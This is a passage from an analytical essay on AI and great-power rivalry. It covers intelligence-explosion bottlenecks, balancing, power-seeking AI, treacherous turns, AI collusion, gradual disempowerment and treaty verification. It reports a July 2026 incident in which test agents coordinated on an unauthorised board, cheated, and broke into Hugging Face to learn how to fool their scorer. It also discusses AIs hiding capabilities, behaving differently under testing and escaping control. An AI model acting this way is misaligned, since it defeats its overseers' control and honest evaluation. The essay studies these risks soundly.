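where L is the amount of human labour and σ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. The formula gives these ceilings, as multiples of what the people could do alone:

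| Share of tasks AI can do | Tasks cannot replace one another (σ near 0) | Tasks can partly replace one another (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

So a bottleneck sets a limit, but once AI can do nine tasks in ten, that limit may be too high to be reassuring. Thorstad's objection is strongest if humans still have to do some important part of AI research, such as choosing which problems are worth working on, for a long time. It may also apply to computing power, since an automated researcher still has to wait for its experiments to run.

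Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. In their model this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds one:

- the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster, which they put at about 1
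- the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI, for which they have almost no direct evidence
- the increase in AI capability that comes from better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5 on a scale based on the ECI

The unknown middle quantity must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. They compared this with the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that a recent model had made them four times as productive. Even taken at face value, that is only about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

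This is the best available evidence that an intelligence explosion had not begun by September 2026, but it is rough. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the survey probably overstates the gain, which strengthens their conclusion. However, an average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and they think the effect per point has been growing. Even a loop below the threshold can speed up research for as long as companies keep adding chips and staff.

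People inside the companies see a larger rise than the average. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. The newest model did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The company has an interest in reporting impressive numbers, and lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. Outside forecasters were more cautious. In August 2025, a panel of experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and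 a panel of people with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent.

Those who expect an intelligence explosion have also exaggerated how explosive it could be. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examined models in which AI capability becomes infinite within a finite time. He found that they depend on the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes to produce the system that carries out the next. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and capability cannot become infinite however much each round adds. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, because training a model and making a chip both take time. On his account, growth would speed up for a while, settle at a much faster steady rate, and eventually level off.

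This rules out the most extreme scenario but leaves most of the danger to rivals. In a toy model that Ord discusses, computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, reaching infinity after four years. If a doubling could never take less than one month, speed would stay finite. But a rival four months behind would still fall from 89 per cent of the leader's speed, when doublings take two years, to a sixteenth of it, when they take one month. Ord lists wider gaps of this kind, and a greater chance that the winner takes everything, among the reasons for restricting self-improvement.

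Fast progress in AI research might not bring fast progress in everything that matters to an army. Ord points out that recent gains have relied heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect any early acceleration to favour software and mathematics over messier work. A state could have by far the world's best AI for programming but only a modest lead in making steel, training crews or predicting what an enemy will do.

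### From a design to usable power

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon imagines that an AGI comes up with a brilliant way to use drone swarms. People would still have to make many small decisions to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make more before they could fight with the new weapons. The people making these decisions want different things and withhold information from one another, and better ideas do not remove those conflicts. Rendall and colleagues attribute a similar point about procurement and production to the defence analyst Paul Scharre.

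Military history supports this view. The American government chose the builder of the F-35 fighter in 2001, but the first squadron wasn't ready for combat until 2015. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (*AI and International Security*, 2026) that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared the technology to a feast in front of someone whose "jaw is wired shut". Fearon concludes that the biggest gains may go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best, which need not be the country that built AGI first.

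Defenders of the opposing view reply that most of these delays come from people, and that machines might not share them. A robot factory has no workforce to recruit, and drones don't need years of flying lessons because every copy can receive the same software at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even research that depends on equipment and experiments could advance dramatically, because enormous numbers of AI researchers would design better experiments and use equipment more fully. Governments can also move faster when war forces them to. Ukrainian drone makers have changed their designs within weeks in response to Russian jamming, so part of the F-35's 14 years was a choice.

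The leader would be slowed by having to rely on today's industry to build its first automated factories. If these began with 1 per cent of the country's output and doubled every year, they would need between six and seven years to match the rest of the economy as it stood at the start. If they doubled every three months, they would need about 20 months. A rival that was four months behind would start its own factories four months later. With yearly doublings, the leader would have only 26 per cent more of them at any moment, which would be useful but far from enough to control the world. Local politics can cause further delay. Cunningham and colleagues note that opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

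Pruet and colleagues, who wrote their paper at OpenAI, point to a different consequence of slow procurement. If AI made research on undersea detection ten times faster from 2030, then before the last of the US Navy's new submarines had gone to sea, the science would be far ahead of what the Navy expected them to face during their working lives. Slow procurement would then be a weakness for whoever owned the submarines, but it would also delay anyone who hoped to hunt them, because they couldn't use the new science until they had put sensors in the water.

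Cyberattacks are the main exception to all of this, since they need no factories. Fearon accepts that a state which alone could disable its enemy's military communications, while removing every intruder from its own, would be much stronger in conventional war, at least for a time. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If it is, a short lead would be most useful at the very beginning, and the leader would have to exploit it before the victim repaired its systems. (He also argues that nuclear weapons would protect a state that had fallen far behind in everything else.)

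### When others combine against a leader, and when they join it

Even a leader that is stronger than any single rival may not be stronger than all of them together. Suppose one state has 40 per cent of the world's military and industrial strength, and three others have 20 per cent each. The leader could defeat any one of them but not an alliance of all three. Each of the three has reason to help the others, because it would be weaker and more isolated if they fell. Scholars call this balancing. In 1813 and 1814 Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria together defeated Napoleon, whom none of them could have beaten alone.

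The same example shows how unreliable balancing is. The European powers went through two decades of failed coalitions before one succeeded, and as late as 1812 Prussia and Austria sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia. Each state would rather rely on the others to protect it. If the leader's share in the example rose from 40 to 60 per cent, the alliance would come too late however united it was. States therefore do best to balance early, but that is when the threat is hardest to prove.

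States sometimes do the opposite and join the stronger side, which scholars call bandwagoning. Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), found that Middle Eastern states between 1955 and 1979 balanced far more often than they bandwagoned. He argued that states respond to threats and not to power alone, so a distant leader with no apparent wish to conquer provokes less opposition than an aggressive neighbour. He expected bandwagoning mainly from states that were weak, had no useful allies, and believed they could appease the leader. Randall Schweller later objected that states also join the stronger side because they hope to share in its gains. William Wohlforth argued that the United States' lead after the Cold War was too large for balancing to be worth trying.

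AI would make one part of balancing easier, because an ally can copy a trained model for almost nothing but cannot copy a fleet. Chinese companies that publish open-weight models already reduce other countries' dependence on American ones, without any treaty. Chips are harder to share. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they use. All three depend on American protection to some degree. A coalition against China could start with nearly the whole supply chain, while a coalition against the United States would first have to win over some of America's closest partners.

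A leader rich enough to buy other countries' consent could also use its wealth to keep a coalition from forming. A small country with no realistic AI project of its own would lose little by promising not to start one, while China or Russia would lose much more. Alliances also take time to form. Talks on what became NATO began in March 1948, and the members signed the treaty in April 1949. A coalition that took 13 months to form could restrain a leader whose advantage was growing slowly, but it would be of little use in an intelligence explosion that took four months.

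### What would count against this view

The claim that rivals soon catch up would be seriously weakened if leads lengthened from four months to a year or more while the leader's research was also speeding up. The recent change from three months to four is too small to show this, and followers might fall further behind for a while simply because they had fewer chips. The strongest evidence against the claim that research will not speed up enough would be a company whose progress kept accelerating while its computing power and staff stayed constant. An earlier sign would be research productivity rising by well over 15 per cent for each ECI point gained from one model to the next.

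The claim about factories and armies would fail if a state began taking new kinds of weapons from design to large-scale use in weeks, with robots doing most of the work. Balancing would look doubtful if capable middle powers, such as France or India, gave up independent AI projects in return for access to the leader's. Any one of these changes alone would leave the sceptics with other arguments, since a long lead is of limited use if nobody can build anything with it, and fast factories help little if the rival has them four months later. But much of the evidence would first appear inside a company or a secret government project, so other states might learn that the sceptics were wrong only after the lead had grown.

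## The view that a superintelligence would take control for itself

Both sides in the debate over AI leads mostly assume that a superintelligence would obey the state that built it. Many people who study AI risk doubt this more than any other step in the argument. If they are right, the AI itself could end up in control, rather than any state.

### Why almost any goal might lead to a search for power

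Some things are useful for any goal. More money and computing power will help an AI whether it is trying to cure a disease or make paperclips, and it can do neither if somebody switches it off. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, set out this argument in 2008. Bostrom later listed five intermediate goals that an AI would probably adopt whatever its final goal was: staying in existence, keeping its final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. He called this tendency instrumental convergence.

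The argument doesn't require the AI to have feelings. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system can follow a complicated strategy whether or not it is conscious. "Seeking" power here means only that the system reliably chooses actions that bring it more power.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a simplified case, an AI can end up in any of ten final states. In one of them it is switched off, and it can reach the other nine only by staying on. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten highest, it does best by staying on in nine cases out of ten. But this result assumes goals are picked at random, whereas developers train a system until they like its behaviour, which may favour goals that need little power. Staying switched on also requires far less power than ruling the world.

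An AI that sought power would be less alarming if people could be sure that they shared its final goal. But training rewards a system for what it does and reveals little about why. A system that behaves well because it cares about people earns the same rewards as one that behaves well because it expects a test. Rendall and colleagues add that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

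The same paper compares this reasoning with neorealism, another name for Waltz's structural realism. Waltz expected states to compete whatever their ideology, because each must put its survival first. In the argument about AI, a machine takes the place of the state.

States have no authority above them, but an AI in a company's data centre has owners who can inspect, retrain or delete it, which weakens part of the comparison between the two. By realist logic, the AI would therefore obey for as long as its owners stayed in charge, and turn to self-help only once it had become too strong for them. A race between states would bring the AI's position closer to that of a state. Governments would want systems that served their own interests rather than humanity's, and systems that neglected power would lose influence to those that pursued it.

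### The drive to arm

Turchin and Denkenberger develop the comparison with states furthest in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. They argue that an AI whose goals cover the whole Earth, or have no limit in space or time, will need the means to defeat anyone who might stop it. Its potential enemies include its creators, states, other teams building AI, and any AIs those teams produce. They define militarisation broadly, as acquiring the means to kill an opponent or change its will without negotiating. By that definition, disabling a country's missiles without hurting anybody would still be an act of war.

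They think a benevolent AI would also arm itself. If it aimed to protect everyone alive, it would have to reach people in countries whose governments objected, and it might accept some deaths for a much greater good. As a warning, they cite Soviet communism, which began with the aim of improving workers' lives and ended up spending a large part of the country's resources on the Cold War. The danger would be greatest early on, when an AI was already powerful but had little time or foresight, and so was more likely to choose crude methods.

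The conclusion follows only for AIs with very large goals. A system that has to design a bridge by Friday within a fixed budget has no use for an army. Turchin and Denkenberger reply, in effect, that such a system would have little influence on world events, and that the AIs competing for control would be the ones that armed themselves. They also cite a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which rational agents trade as long as trade gets them more than force would. An AI might therefore cooperate while it was weak and stop once it was strong, without any change in its goals.

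The drive for power may also conflict with the drive for self-improvement. An AI that builds a more capable successor can't be certain that the successor will share its goals or let it survive. Salib (2026) therefore argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that self-improvement is less likely than people generally assume. An AI considering whether to build a superintelligence would have the same reasons to fear it that humans do. This is a good reason to expect some caution from an AI with no rivals. An AI in an arms race might take the risk anyway, just as governments might, and human developers could still build the successor themselves.

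### Seizure with a government's help

People usually imagine an AI seizing power by revolt. It behaves well while it is weak, then turns on its makers once they can no longer stop it, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI could gain power more easily by helping its owners conquer the world. A rebel AI would have to escape its owners and improve itself at the same time, and it would make enemies of everyone from the start. An AI that helped its owners would have their money and protection, and their engineers' help when something went wrong. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the owners to be a military organisation, which would have the resources and a motive for conquest.

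An AI whose own government distrusted it could offer its help to another. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who in 2016 imagined an AI sending copies of itself to foreign governments "with the promise of helping them attain world domination". He thought governments with little to lose would be the best candidates. If a government believed it had a 5 per cent chance of surviving without the AI, and a 30 per cent chance that the AI would keep its promise, accepting would be rational if it cared only about its own survival. But everyone else would face a 70 per cent chance that the AI had lied and would rule them itself.

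States at war have accepted help from people whose aims they did not share. In April 1917 the German government let Lenin cross Germany by train because it expected him to weaken Russia. He took Russia out of the war, but the Bolsheviks also worked for a revolution in Berlin.

Balance-of-power theory suggests that states would resist a takeover by combining against an AI that was becoming stronger than all of them, as they combined against Napoleon. But they would have to recognise the threat first. Other governments could observe Napoleon's territory and army, whereas a misaligned AI might be running inside the ministries of several governments, and each government might think its own copy was loyal. Rivalry would also make a government reluctant to tell the others that its most important system had misbehaved.

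### Gradual handover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without an AI revolt. Governments and economies have served people reasonably well partly because they have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, for example, individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could raise its revenue from AI companies and fight its wars with machines. Citizens would still have their votes but would lose the leverage that comes from being needed. The changes would reinforce one another, because companies that depended little on human workers could spend their wealth on shaping laws and public opinion.

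Military competition would speed this up. Two rival states might both use AI to plan their defences. If one requires a committee to spend a week reviewing every recommendation while the other acts within an hour, the committee will soon look like a danger to national security. Turchin and Denkenberger found an early version of this idea in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959). A character predicts that each superpower will build an electronic brain to direct its strategy, that each brain will first ask to be made bigger, and that parliaments will lose their say because debate takes time that the enemy could use.

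Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent, the Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They think automation might appeal particularly to weaker states that are losing ground. But delegation need not be permanent. A legislature can take a power back, and an AI that makes better decisions may remain an adviser that people can overrule. The argument works only if taking control back would become too damaging for any one state, which is much more plausible for missile defence than for schools or hospitals.

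Handing control to machines in each state would not by itself end great-power rivalry. Even if machines made the decisions in Washington and Beijing, the two governments would still have no authority above them and could still go to war.

### If rival states each have a superintelligence

The number of superintelligences depends on how close together projects finish. Turchin and Denkenberger considered 1,000 teams that each succeed at a random time within the same year, which would put the first two about eight hours apart. They admit that most real teams are not trying to build general AI. With ten serious teams, the same assumption gives an average gap of about 33 days, which might be long enough for a fast-improving leader to stop the others.

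Two superintelligences with the same goals would have no reason to fight. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that one could switch itself off, or that the two could merge if their goals differed only in details. A merger would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agency at the top of the world order, without a conquest. AIs might also be able to prove that they will keep a bargain by showing each other their source code, which governments can't do. That would do much to solve the commitment problem. But an AI could fake the code it showed, and if neither could be sure that the other was honest, both would have to arm. The result could be a cold war between machines that is stable most of the time but always at risk of an accident.

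The effect on people is hard to predict. In a war between AIs, humans could die as bystanders or as targets. If both AIs valued human life, each could threaten people to put pressure on the other. The AIs could also collude. Two systems that the United States and China had built to watch each other might find that they had more in common with one another than with their owners, and divide the world between them. Each government would then believe that its own AI was loyal, and the rivalry might appear to continue for some time after it had stopped mattering.

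### The case for extinction

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that "a plausible default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe", by which he meant human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. His argument combined three claims. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its intelligence would not guarantee humane goals, since almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. And whatever its goal, it would probably seek resources, including the land, energy and materials that people need to stay alive.

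Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a stronger conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line, nobody can say exactly what goals a system will end up with. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. Once people were clever enough, they invented sweeteners that satisfied the taste without supplying energy. A superintelligence might similarly satisfy the goals its training had given it in ways that had nothing to do with human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that engineers could not learn from this failure, as they normally do, because it would leave no survivors.

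A superintelligence could kill people without malice. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking, who compared it to an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. A rough calculation shows how people could die as a side effect of economic growth. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an automated economy began at 20 terawatts and doubled its energy use every year, within 13 years it would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The Earth's surface would become uninhabitable for people long before then.

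### Doubts about the premises

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), examines when a gain in AI's power would mean a loss of humanity's. AI could gain power without humanity losing it. A patient is not worse off because her surgeon is more capable than she is, provided she can still refuse the operation. Someone who expects a takeover has to show that AI systems would gain power over the things people need to control their own lives. Bostrom thought competition for resources would lead to this. Bales's argument doesn't refute him, but it does mean that his claim needs its own evidence.

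Others have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and do it. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would come to the same moral views, and that an AI could understand a moral truth without acting on it.

Another reply is that an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity. The Earth receives only about a billionth of the Sun's energy, so an AI with even a slight concern for people could leave them the planet and take nearly everything else. Yudkowsky answers that a billionaire does not give a billionth of his fortune to every stranger who would like it. That is fair if the AI has no concern for people at all. But it would be trained largely on human writing, and nobody knows whether that would leave it with a little concern or none.

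Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40 per cent put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or more, though such AI would not necessarily be superintelligent. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be very confident either that misaligned power-seeking was a large threat to humanity's existence or that it was no threat.

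### Would a ruler destroy what it could tax?

Even an AI with no concern for people might keep them alive for what they produce. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives a simple model in which an AI wants zinc to make paperclips and humans own the zinc. If humans can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't, but several AIs control different territories, people can move away from whichever takes the most, and this competition protects them by limiting what each AI takes.

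The model becomes most relevant to world rule when there is only one AI, or when the AIs collude, and people have nowhere to go. The AI can take everything now, worth S, after which people produce so little that it can take only s in each later period. Or it can tax them in every period and get T, which is less than S but more than s. Thompson writes δ for the value that the AI places today on one unit of zinc in the next period. It prefers to tax if

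δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the condition becomes δ ≥ 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet it easily, because a machine that can keep copies of itself has no natural lifespan, so it has reason to value the future highly. He concludes that it would rule as a rational autocrat and might bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would produce more.

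The worst outcome in the model requires three conditions at once:

- humans can't credibly punish the AI
- they have no way to leave for a rival's territory
- the AI is short-sighted

Thompson argues that people have some protection even if an AI has only one chance to take from them. They can refuse to produce more than they need for themselves until the AI pays in advance, since it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. He leaves out the possibility that the AI would threaten them into working.

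The conditions look much less reassuring if the AI doesn't need human output. Suppose that after removing the people, its robots could work the same land and mines and produce 50 in every later period. Then s is 50, more than the 40 it could raise in tax. The condition for taxing becomes δ ≥ 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, which is impossible because δ is always less than 1. The AI therefore takes everything no matter how patient it is, and it gains more by doing so the more it values the future. It doesn't have to meet the third condition. The second condition would hardly matter either, since rival AIs would have no reason to attract people who produced nothing they wanted.

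One of Thompson's two answers is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. An AI might leave zinc mining to people because it has better uses for its computing power. But people also need land, food and energy, and an AI that can build more robots will compare what people produce with what it could get from those resources itself. American farmers once relied on horses and mules, which numbered about 26 million around 1915. By 1960, after tractors had become cheaper, there were about 3 million.

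His other answer is that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to limit any harm it did by accident. It is unclear what they could pay with. If the AI has no use for anything people make, they can offer only the resources they already hold, which it could take anyway.

The model is more convincing about an earlier period, when an AI still depended on people to run power stations and chip factories. The AI would then have a strong reason to keep them alive and productive, but it might do so by enslaving them. Thompson finds that a patient AI would provide enslaved people with food, healthcare and education where these increased production. This is an argument that a superintelligence would choose tyranny over extinction, but only while people were useful to it.

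### Whether people and AI could strike a bargain

If people and an AI would both lose by fighting, they should be able to find terms that both prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's analysis of war between states to this case and finds a higher risk of war than usual.

Poor information is one reason people and AIs might fight. Suppose the two sides dispute resources worth 100 and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both believe they have a 65 per cent chance of winning, each values war at 65 − 10 = 55, and no division of 100 can give both of them 55. States make such mistakes about each other's armies. Goldstein thinks people and AIs would make them more often, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and each side would struggle to understand how the other reasons.

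The other reason is the commitment problem. An AI that could lose to humans today might be unbeatable after its next improvement, so humans have little reason to trust its promises about what it would do then. They have a reason to shut it down while they can, and the AI, expecting this, has a reason to hide its abilities or strike first. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma in which both sides might attack even if they would prefer to cooperate. People and AIs also lack the borders and customary limits that help states keep wars from spreading.

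Goldstein is writing about AI with roughly human abilities, so his analysis applies best to the period when either side could win. A far stronger superintelligence would have little need to bargain. His remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on improvements and a role for AI systems in democratic institutions. The cap would address the shift in power directly, but states in a race would find it hard to accept. A role in democratic institutions might give an AI a reason to keep the peace, but it would also give the AI some of the power people feared it would take.

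### The July 2026 incident

Until recently, the evidence for power-seeking came mainly from arguments and small laboratory tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

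OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym and meant each to work alone. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. They soon found a general way to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their recorded reasoning, the most common motive was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. A single internal model accounted for most of the activity, and the publicly known GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 per cent.

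Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports in her personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that some volunteered to end their own attempts early so the others could learn from the result.

The incident is good evidence that many agents can act together outside their authorisation, over several days, without being told to. It also fits part of the argument about instrumental convergence, since agents with the narrow goal of passing a test sought information, allies and access to other people's computers. It fits the claim about self-preservation less well, because some agents gave up their own runs for the group. It also doesn't show that the AIs of rival states would collude, because these agents all came from one company, were mostly copies of one model, and were working on the same kind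 of task.

The findings show no sign of a bid for political power. The agents were trying to get a better score, and the investigators found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, although many of their techniques for fooling the scorer could also have misled a human reader. Cotra nevertheless thinks the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That operation could then recruit each new model and spread through the company, and later into governments, as they handed over more of their work to AI.

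Her "halfway" is a subjective judgement, and the later steps depend on a company missing the operation through several generations of models. The strongest evidence for her view would be agents that stayed hidden and kept gathering access after they had no test left to pass. The investigators couldn't rule this out, because nearly all their data came from that one week in July. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July.

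## The view that states could unite by agreement

States could also choose to create an authority above themselves. Each would give up some independence out of self-interest, expecting to be safer if the others did the same. Supporters of this view argue that some technologies are too dangerous for a world without a common authority, and that governments can strike a better bargain before superintelligence exists than afterwards.

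### Technologies that anarchy might not contain

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one by luck. An atomic bomb, for example, needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, anyone could have destroyed a city.

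His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- states cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every forbidden act
- the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake
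- people and governments have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The case that matters most for great powers is what he calls "safe first strike", in which a new weapon strongly tempts states to attack first although all of them would be better off if nobody did. He lists AI and swarms of killer drones among the technologies that could create this temptation. An effective global authority could forbid such attacks, send inspectors, and perhaps keep its own arsenal to deter states from cheating. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, the authority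 would also have to make every state police its own population, including states that objected on privacy grounds.

This authority would have to prevent great-power war and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave most other matters to its members. Bostrom accepts that one superpower strong enough to impose safety measures on everybody else would also meet the need, so the hypothesis does not favor agreement in particular. Danger also does not reliably bring states together. Both sides in the Cold War knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, but their arsenals still grew to a peak of about 70,000 warheads.

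### A bargain before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse give states a more selfish reason to agree. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they suggest that the United States and China could promise that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A state with a 20 per cent chance of winning may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of all future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything.

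Whether it is worth more depends on how a government values extra resources. Suppose it values a share s at √s, so the first few per cent, which keep its people fed and safe, matter much more than the last few. Then:

- the guaranteed share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45
- the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0 = 0.20

The stronger state also gains from an agreement. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, it values the race at 0.80 and a guaranteed 80 per cent share at about 0.89. It would accept any share above 64 per cent, because √0.64 = 0.8, and the weaker state would accept any share above 4 per cent, because √0.04 = 0.2. That leaves 32 per cent to bargain over.

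The bargain can still work if rivals disagree about their chances of winning, as long as they are not too overconfident. If each thought it had a 65 per cent chance, each would want a share of at least 42 per cent, so an equal split would satisfy both. If each put its chance above about 71 per cent, no division would satisfy both.

The result depends heavily on the square root, which makes each extra per cent worth less than the last. A government that valued every extra per cent equally would gain from the deal only by avoiding the costs and dangers of the race. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to create so much wealth that even a modest share would make a country very rich, which favours caution. But security is also at stake. A state with 20 per cent of the world's power may be unable to defend itself against one with 80 per cent, and may therefore doubt that the deal guarantees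 it anything.

The incentive to share disappears once a winner is known. The winner would then get a payoff of 1 from keeping everything and 0.89 from honouring the deal. The difference is small, but the winner no longer needs protection against losing, and the loser has nothing to offer in return. Even before the race is decided, a state that thought it had a 95 per cent chance of winning would demand a share of at least 90 per cent. A deal is therefore easiest to reach while the race looks close, but the commitment problem would remain once one side had won.

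### Whether machines could hold states to their word

Rivals have sometimes kept agreements that they could check. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

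Some AI development would be easy to inspect, as missiles are, and some would be hard, as germ weapons are. The largest systems need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which inspectors can measure. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check that the snapshots matched. States might accept inspection more readily if an AI did it, because the AI could read a rival's records, report only whether they showed a breach, and delete everything else.

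Software is much harder to control. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limits on computing or restrict research as well, which can leave very little for inspectors to find.

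The value of cheating also depends on what the treaty allows everyone else, so a stricter ban might make cheating more tempting. A secret site with 100,000 chips would matter little if lawful projects were running ten million, but it could be decisive if states had dismantled nearly all their chips.

A state can verify that its rival has kept a promise so far. To bind the rival in future, states might build the promise into their military AI systems. Each government could let the other's engineers watch the training of the AI that would command its forces, and check that the AI would refuse to attack their country. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the related suggestion that states could better judge the threat from a foreign system if they could verify the rules it followed.

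But a later president could retrain the system or build another without the rule. The treaty could require keys from both governments for any change, along with an alarm to warn each side of tampering. The warning would help only if the other side could still respond. To stop a determined ruler, the AI would need enough power to prevent its own replacement. It would then be a singleton, and no government could correct its goals if its makers had got them wrong.

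A less ambitious commitment might be enough, lasting only until the weaker state had received something the leader could not take back, such as its own superintelligence and the means to defend itself. Each state could then protect its share without relying on the other's promise. The rivalry would continue, though more safely if defence proved easier than attack, and twice as many systems would have to be safe.

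### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried something similar with nuclear weapons. In June 1946, while the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onward, and would have wide powers of inspection. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

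Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban and destroy all atomic weapons, and the great powers would keep their vetoes. The American plan would have required Moscow to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the Americans still had theirs, and the Soviet plan would have required Washington to disarm before it had any way to detect cheating. On 30 December the commission approved the American version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow could see from the vote how often it would be in the minority under such an authority. The Soviet Union later blocked the plan in the Security Council.

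Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and many historians doubt that he would have stopped for any agreement, even one with better terms. A state that is behind in AI would face the same choice, because it would have to give up its best hope of catching up before it could be sure that the leading state would share.

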